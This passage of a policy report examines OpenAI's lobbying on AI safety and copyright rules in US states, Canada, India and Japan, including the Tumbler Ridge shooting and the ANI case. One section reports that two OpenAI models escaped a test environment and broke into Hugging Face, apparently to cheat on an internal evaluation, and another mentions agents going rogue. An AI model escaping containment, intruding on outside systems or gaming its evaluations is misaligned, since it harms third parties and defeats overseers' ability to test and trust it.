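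Calvin is an opponent with a stake in these bills, but Lehane's account supports part of the charge. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the two laws through the governors' offices, because Newsom and Hochul worried that strict rules would drive AI business out of their states. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Lehane and Calvin disagree about whether OpenAI's influence improved the laws.

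### Reverse federalism

Lehane modelled reverse federalism on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy. The industry had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical privacy laws while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy campaigners thought most of those laws favoured the industry too heavily, particularly because they did not let individuals sue. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to reassure a public that was turning against AI.

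Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed what he wanted the states to have in common:

- a published safety framework with risk assessments;
- reports of serious incidents;
- independent audits.

He warned states against adding much more, particularly against managing major national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should do. Kwon had defended the same division of labour in 2024. OpenAI had come to accept state laws on frontier safety, but it still wanted the federal government to test the models.

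Illinois is the best evidence that OpenAI's position had changed in substance. SB 315 combined disclosure rules like those in California and New York with mandatory outside audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of those two states' laws without the audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the bill. He called the company's earlier state lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, described the whole strategy as a search for permissive rules and the Illinois law as emulating the language of the other two, a description of the law that is too harsh given the audits.

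### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A month later OpenAI asked California to close this gap. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect them with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

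Lehane went further on 9 September, calling for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. He repeated the June agenda's support for compulsory testing, a reversal of the voluntary scheme proposed in 2025. He also asked for independent assessments and clear rules on reporting incidents. He said the rules should apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems.

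He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that Newsom had signed two of the four on 8 September, although Lehane wrote the next day that all four were still on their way to the governor.

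On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law is apparently SB 1119 renamed, since the same three legislators wrote it. It requires age verification, parental controls and crisis support, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs. O'Leary led OpenAI's side of the talks, which one source told Forlini were intense at times. OpenAI said its role was to educate lawmakers about how the models work. It is not known which clauses OpenAI opposed or changed.

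### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI says it changed its position because AI became more capable and more dangerous. The timing of its requests since August 2026 fits that explanation. OpenAI asked for monitoring during development just after its own models' behavior had shown the need for it, and around the time it paused some work on a new model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, also connected the September call to agents that had gone rogue.

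But OpenAI began turning to the states earlier. It was shaping laws in California and New York in 2025 and endorsed the Illinois bill in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The explanation Lehane gave Politico that month was mostly political. He said these Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, and the question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. Congress was deadlocked, so matching state laws offered another way to get the national standard OpenAI wanted.

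His account supports the more sceptical explanation, that OpenAI goes wherever it expects the friendliest rules. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's apparently contradictory positions are consistent with wanting to draft the rules itself. Her main evidence is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave the network tens of millions of dollars. The network has campaigned for a national framework that would override state AI laws, and has spent well over $1 million opposing the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. OpenAI, meanwhile, cites the act as a model for other states.

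Brockman gave the money himself, so it does not prove that OpenAI was secretly opposing its own stated policy. The donation still fairly counts against the company, because Brockman helps run OpenAI and Common Dreams reported that Lehane was involved in setting up Leading the Future. A legislator who hears OpenAI's staff praise a bill might reasonably wonder whether sponsoring a stricter one would bring opposition from Leading the Future at the next election.

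The sceptical explanation works less well for the rules OpenAI has accepted since May. If OpenAI had only wanted the lightest rules, it could have asked Illinois to copy California, as Calvin expected, and it had no obvious need to reopen SB 53. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly safety rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the rules might be necessary. This commercial motive is limited for now because SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger if California lowered that threshold. Another possible motive is the planned stock market listing, mentioned in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), since investors may want evidence that the company can control its models.

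Politics probably explains why OpenAI started working with the states, but the incidents and more capable models better explain why it later asked for stricter rules. Its position on a single national standard has barely changed since 2024. A federal bill that imposed strong safety duties but left stricter state laws in place would be a good test of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI should be able to support such a bill if its main concern is safety, but it would have good reason to oppose it if it mainly wants to limit the states.

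### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious dispute between OpenAI and a government in Park's region was over one ChatGPT user. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the user's account, and OpenAI banned it after human review. The company did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026) later explained to Canadian ministers that this was because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

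The Wall Street Journal then revealed that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the police months earlier. *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), an opinion article on Schneier on Security, also criticised the company's conduct after the shooting. According to the article, an OpenAI representative met the British Columbia government without mentioning the account, and the company went to law enforcement only afterwards.

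Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February to explain its threshold for contacting police (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him. Solomon was disappointed that the company had brought "no substantial new safety measures" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*). The next day he told reporters that there was "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*).

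It is unclear whether Park attended the meeting with Solomon. The Gentle Light, an obscure website, named Park as the regional policy head who met Solomon after the revelations. The established news outlets described the visitors only as senior leaders or members of the safety team. Schneier on Security's article also mentions a meeting between Solomon and OpenAI's top regional lobbyist, but doesn't name the lobbyist or give a date. Park's job makes attendance plausible, but this evidence is not enough to establish it.

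The ministers do not seem to have thought OpenAI had broken an existing duty to report. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to change the rules if the company did not act quickly, but did not publicly threaten penalties under current law. Canada had twice tried and failed to pass an online harms act, according to *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*.

In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary made four commitments on OpenAI's behalf. The company would work with the Canadian government and outside experts to keep improving its criteria for referring users to the police. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement, direct distressed users to local help, and get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts. The last commitment responded to another failure, as OpenAI had discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account only after the police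 released the shooter's name.

OpenAI had made the most important change several months before the shooting, when it loosened its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June. In her letter, she neither described nor promised a review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Outsiders could not check her claim about the June account because OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

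Solomon welcomed the commitments but complained that they came without "a detailed plan", Global News reported. His complaint was fair, since the letter contained no deadlines. He raised the matter with Sam Altman in a video call on 4 March and supported the British Columbia premier's demand for an apology, according to The Canadian Press' *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (2026). Altman agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate future threats, according to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

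By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, Solomon said in rdnewsnow's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The arrangement was still voluntary, but it gave the government a way to check OpenAI's procedures, which the February letter had not done. In September, after new media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. According to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), it was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill his government had already proposed or separate legislation.

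## India and Japan: Pragya Misra, Tadao Nagasaki and lighter national rules

Neither India nor Japan imposes duties on developers of the most capable models comparable to those in the EU AI Act or California's SB 53. Both governments want companies and public bodies to use more AI, and both rely mainly on voluntary guidance. OpenAI's most serious disputes in the two countries have been about copyright.

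### Pragya Misra

Misra has twice been a foreign technology company's first employee in India. She worked at Ernst & Young from 2013 to 2014, then spent four years at the Royal Danish Embassy in New Delhi as sector head for life sciences and transport. The embassy job included policy advocacy for Danish companies, according to Marketing Mind. She became WhatsApp's first Indian hire in 2018 and led its campaign against misinformation that year. She also worked on privacy disputes and the launch of WhatsApp's payment service, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pragya Misra*. Before joining OpenAI, she was director of public affairs at Truecaller, a Swedish caller-identification company, for nearly three years.

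OpenAI hired Pragya Misra in April 2024 to run public policy and partnerships, while India was voting in a general election. *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) describes the appointment as part of OpenAI's effort to win favourable rules. That seems right, since the company hired a government relations specialist before it had any other staff in the country.

OpenAI also had to repair relations in India, because Sam Altman had doubted in 2023 that the country could build large AI models. On a later visit he praised its developers and discussed plans for low-cost AI with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, according to Global Indian's *With India now OpenAI's second largest market, Pragya Misra leads*. It is not known how much Misra contributed to this change.

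Her job widened in November 2025, when she became head of strategy and global affairs for India. Women Entrepreneurs Review's *OpenAI names Pragya Misra as Head of Strategy & Global Affairs* (2025) reported the promotion on 3 November. In a LinkedIn post quoted in afaqs!'s *OpenAI promotes Pragya Misra to lead India strategy*, she described the new role as driving "a unified long-term India strategy across product, policy, partnerships, and ecosystem development". Her three aims were to support the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing power and AI development; to make OpenAI's best models accessible and affordable; and to build partnerships that promote inclusion, learning and innovation. She didn't call for any change in the law in this post, which is one of her clearest policy statements.

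By October 2026 Misra was talking mostly about customers. According to Rediff, she said that Cars24, a used-car company, had won back nearly 12 per cent of lost sellers with OpenAI's models, and that a healthcare company had saved about 8 million rupees by building its own customer database with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Her move to business development a month later was therefore a smaller change than the titles suggest. When she announced it, Rediff reported, she recalled that her early work had been about building relationships and "leading policy and government engagement".

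OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a new India policy lead. Some of the work falls to Prabhjeet Singh, its first managing director for India, who was due to start in September 2026. *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Singh spent nearly 11 years at Uber, the last six as president for India and South Asia, and was previously an associate partner at McKinsey. He will help government bodies adopt AI and handle regulatory work alongside his commercial duties, according to *Uber India President Prabhjeet Singh Joins OpenAI as India MD* (2026), so Indian officials with complaints about ChatGPT may now have to take them to the person responsible for selling it.

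### India's voluntary guidelines

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover many of the risks. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and recommend a group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary commitments by companies. Developers face no penalty solely for ignoring the guidelines.

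India is stricter about AI-generated content. Since February 2026, its IT rules have required online platforms to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video. The rules cover what people make and share with AI, and do not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

OpenAI's main announcement for India, published three months after the guidelines, does not mention them. The company has little reason to object to a voluntary system that encourages adoption, but its silence is weak evidence that it endorses the guidelines.

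### The proposal for compulsory licences

The government has considered a much heavier duty on copyright. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee on AI and copyright, made up of lawyers, academics and members from two government departments and the technology trade body Nasscom. Its working paper came out on 8 December 2025, and Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* gave 7 January as the deadline for public comments.

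The committee rejected two familiar solutions. One was an exception that would let developers analyse copyrighted works without paying, which large technology companies favoured. The other was voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It proposed a compulsory blanket licence instead:

- AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed.
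- Publishers and artists could not refuse.
- Developers would pay royalties set under the law.
- A single non-profit body would collect the money, including for creators who were not its members, LexisNexis reported.

This would give OpenAI legal certainty and access to a great deal of material, but OpenAI could not negotiate the price with each publisher. Creators would be paid but would lose control over their work. Nasscom dissented from the committee's recommendation and preferred an exception for data analysis.

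It is unclear whether OpenAI responded to the proposal, but its views elsewhere suggest it would dislike the royalties. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), OpenAI credited the American approach with sustaining US leadership in technology and urged Britain to "avoid policy uncertainty". In India, it has argued in court that the law already allows it to train on freely accessible articles without a licence. The compulsory licence was still a proposal when the court gave its first answer in July 2026.

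### ANI's case against OpenAI

Asian News International (ANI), a large news agency, became the first Indian media company to sue OpenAI when it filed a case in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI asked the court to stop OpenAI from storing or using its content until the case was decided, but Justice Amit Bansal refused the request on 24 July 2026.

| Issue | ANI's argument | OpenAI's argument | Provisional finding |
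|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The Delhi court can hear the case | Training and servers were outside India | The court can hear it, since ANI is based in Delhi and OpenAI serves Indian users |
| Training | Copying articles without a licence is infringement | This was private use of openly available material | Storage was copying, but an exception allowed it |
| ChatGPT's answers | They reproduced substantial parts of articles | They were summaries or paraphrases | The examples were not similar enough to infringe |

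The training question depended on "fair dealing", the part of Indian copyright law that permits certain uses without the owner's consent. Bansal first considered whether training fitted one of the permitted purposes, "private or personal use, including research". He decided that a company's use could be private if nobody outside the company could read or download the stored articles, and that research no longer had to be done by humans. He also decided that OpenAI's commercial motive did not rule out the exception, because Parliament had excluded commercial use from some other exceptions but not this one.

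He then asked whether the use was fair. He found that ANI had not shown that OpenAI used its articles for anything except training, or that it had lost subscribers or sales as a result. He also found considerable public benefits, including translation and tools for disabled people. He sided with OpenAI on both tests, at least provisionally.

The finding is narrower than some headlines suggested. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's reading of the decision, points out that ANI's examples dated from after the models' training had ended, so they could not show that the models had memorised its articles. ChatGPT had probably looked the articles up on the web to answer users' questions. Bansal considered the training exception only because OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's work at least temporarily. He left memorisation for trial and did not decide whether the exception would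 protect training on pirated or paywalled material.

Bansal also weighed the harm from an order against the harm from refusing one. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, so money could compensate ANI if it won, but an order might hurt millions of Indian users and companies developing their own models. "It would be economically unviable" to develop a large language model if training required licences from many sources, he wrote, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

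That last argument is much weaker against the government's proposal than against ANI, because the blanket licence is meant to let developers pay one body instead of negotiating with many sources. The royalty rate might still be too high. Parliament could also change the exception OpenAI relies on, even after a final court ruling in the company's favour.

In *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, Bhalla and Singhal expect the decision to make it considerably harder for publishers to push AI companies into licensing deals. But OpenAI lost on jurisdiction, which could matter more in the long run. Bansal provisionally accepted that an Indian court could judge training done on American servers. If that view stands, OpenAI can't avoid Indian copyright law by training elsewhere.

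ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law contains a closed list of exceptions and that Parliament never meant "private or personal use" to cover commercial copying on this scale. *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that ANI also asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for training material if training needs no licence. This is a good question, but a licence with the Financial Times may buy access that OpenAI would not otherwise have, because the newspaper keeps most of its work behind a paywall, while ANI's articles were free to read.

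ANI's other point, that an order covering only its content should do little damage to ChatGPT, is harder to answer, because OpenAI had told the court that this content was a tiny fraction of its training data. Bansal was probably thinking of the other publishers who would follow ANI to court. Two appeal judges told OpenAI to respond and listed the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

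### OpenAI for India and data residency

OpenAI launched OpenAI for India on 18 February 2026 at an international AI summit in Delhi (OpenAI, 2026). Its main partner is Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of Tata's HyperVault data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to one gigawatt. Tata plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its staff over several years, beginning with hundreds of thousands at its technology company. OpenAI also announced more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for universities and other institutions, and new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru.

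OpenAI presented the data centres as "sovereign" infrastructure that would let its best models run inside India and meet government security and data residency requirements. Indian officials had reason to want this. In early 2025 the finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT and similar tools on office devices because the tools might expose confidential documents. India's central bank has required companies to keep payment data in the country since 2018.

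There is not enough evidence to say that the government demanded OpenAI's programme, however. OpenAI cites no such demand, and it introduced data residency for business customers in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea at the same time, in May 2025. In October 2026 Misra offered data residency and local processing as answers to businesses' concerns. The same product serves the government and businesses, which helps OpenAI because its policy and sales teams share contacts.

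Storing data in India also doesn't mean processing it there, since a company can keep a customer's files in Mumbai and still send each question to a computer abroad. Misra said OpenAI offered local processing as well. Neither gives India control over the model, because OpenAI would still decide when to change or withdraw it and would still have to follow American law. A government mainly worried about leaks might be satisfied with local storage and processing, but one worried about depending on a foreign supplier would have good reason to keep funding Indian models.

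### Tadao Nagasaki and the Tokyo policy post

Nagasaki built his career selling technology to Japanese companies. He studied mathematics at California State University, East Bay, joined Dell in 1998 and moved to F5 Networks, an American networking company, in 2000. He became president of its Japanese business in 2006. From 2011 he led Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Japan for twelve and a half years. Geodesic Capital's *Tadao Nagasaki*, a speaker biography, credits him with building Japan's cloud market "from scratch", which is generous. But he did work with public bodies as well as companies, and that experience was useful to OpenAI, which wanted both as customers.

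OpenAI (2024) announced Tadao Nagasaki's appointment on 14 April 2024, when it opened its Tokyo office, its first in Asia. He was to lead "commercial and market engagement efforts" and help build a local team that included global affairs, communications and operations. His recorded statements are mostly commercial too. GeekWire reported that, on joining, he wrote on LinkedIn that it was time for AI "to become the theme of next decades".

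The company could already cite Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo, as a public-sector example. The city had given almost all its employees access to ChatGPT, and 80 per cent had reported higher productivity, although such self-reports are weak evidence. Yokosuka had also formed a network with 21 local governments to share what it learned, which gave OpenAI a route to other officials before the company had a large policy team.

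It is unclear who now runs OpenAI's Japanese policy day to day. Besides the Japan post, the company advertised a Tokyo job as *Head of Japan & Korea Policy & Partnerships*, but it has not widely publicised who got it. Although Japan's rules are light, OpenAI also advertised for a lawyer in January 2026, in *Associate General Counsel, Japan* (2026), to deal with an "increasing AI legislative and regulatory landscape" there and in the wider region.

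### Japan's AI law and its copyright exception

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It is meant mainly to promote AI research and use. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to write a national AI plan, and it obliges businesses to cooperate with government policy. Ministries can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance or advice. The law sets no fines for companies that do not comply, so it relies on Japanese firms' usual willingness to follow official guidance and on the damage public criticism can do.

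Other laws still apply, including the Copyright Act. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of that act has allowed anyone to copy works for data analysis without permission, even commercially. This gives AI developers an explicit right that OpenAI has had to argue for in India. It has two important limits:

1. The copying must not be for the purpose of enjoying the work's expression, or of letting others enjoy it.
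2. It must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

The exception probably covers a developer that copies thousands of cartoons to teach a model what a cat looks like, but it may not cover one that trains a model specifically to reproduce a famous artist's characters. It also doesn't cover the model's output, so the ordinary rules on infringement apply if a generated image is too similar to an existing work and derives from it.

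### The dispute over Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI tested these limits when it released Sora 2, which makes short videos from written instructions. Users soon filled its app with videos of well-known anime and game characters. At first, OpenAI expected copyright owners to ask if they wanted their characters excluded. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, publicly asked the company not to infringe copyright and called manga and anime irreplaceable treasures.

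Japan's Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy group whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October asking it to stop using members' works for training without permission. The association argued that the close resemblance between the model's output and Japanese works showed that OpenAI had copied those works for training, which might itself be infringement. It also objected to the opt-out, saying that anyone using a copyrighted work in Japan generally needs permission first and can't avoid liability by responding to objections later.

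Altman had already promised copyright owners on 3 October that they would get more detailed control over the use of their characters, closer to an opt-in, and said OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who allowed it. He defended the videos as a new kind of fan fiction that many owners found exciting, but accepted that some would not want to take part. That defence has some cultural basis in Japan, where publishers often tolerate comics that fans draw and sell. But those publishers choose what to tolerate and can change their minds, and the original opt-out took away much of that choice.

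The association had a stronger case about the videos than about training. A recognisable character in a finished video is strong evidence of similarity, and Article 30-4 is no defence for the video. For training, the association had to show that OpenAI's copying fell outside the Article 30-4 exception, which resemblance alone does not prove. Its best argument was that OpenAI had trained a model sold for making entertainment partly so that users could enjoy the original expression. Altman's concession covered the videos but did not settle the question of training.

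### OpenAI's proposals for Japan

In the same month as these complaints, OpenAI asked Japan to invest heavily in AI. Its *Japan Economic Blueprint*, published on 22 October 2025, made proposals in three areas: access to AI for people, small firms and public bodies; data centres, chips and energy; and education, including retraining for adults. The proposals, which would increase demand for OpenAI's products, are close to what Sandro Gianella had asked of governments in Lillestrøm four months earlier.

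On 2 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with Japan's Digital Agency, which modernises public services. The agency would give government employees a tool called Gennai that ran on OpenAI's technology, and the two would explore safe uses of AI in public services. OpenAI also promised to support international AI governance through the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, when Japan was chair.

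A voluntary code suits OpenAI better than a new law, and it also suits the Japanese government. Japan had led the G7 process and wanted it to succeed, so support from a leading developer was useful. The Digital Agency's benefit is harder to judge, because the announcement of a pilot is not evidence that Gennai improves public services.

### What OpenAI asks for where the rules are light

In both countries, OpenAI mostly asks governments to use AI and help build the infrastructure for it. It did not request mandatory model testing, independent audits or incident reports in its announcements of OpenAI for India and the Digital Agency partnership, though it supported all three in the United States in 2026.

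One respectable reason for the difference is that OpenAI develops its most capable models in the United States, so an American test could protect Indian and Japanese users without each country repeating it. But that would not give the Indian and Japanese governments the results, or the power to act on them. A company that thought mandatory rules were urgent could at least ask for a system for sharing the results between governments. The more sceptical explanation is that OpenAI accepts binding rules mainly where lawmakers are already going to pass them. Lehane's account of OpenAI's work in the American states supports this explanation, because he expected regulation there whatever the company did.

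OpenAI's requests on copyright differ between the two countries. Japanese law already gives the company a broad right to train on copyrighted work, so it has more to gain from leaving the statute alone and settling complaints about particular products. In India, its right to train depends on a judge's provisional reading of a few words in the law, and the government is considering charging for training. If ministers turn the licence proposal into a bill, OpenAI will need someone in Delhi to replace Misra, who has just left the job, and argue over royalty rates and the bill's wording.
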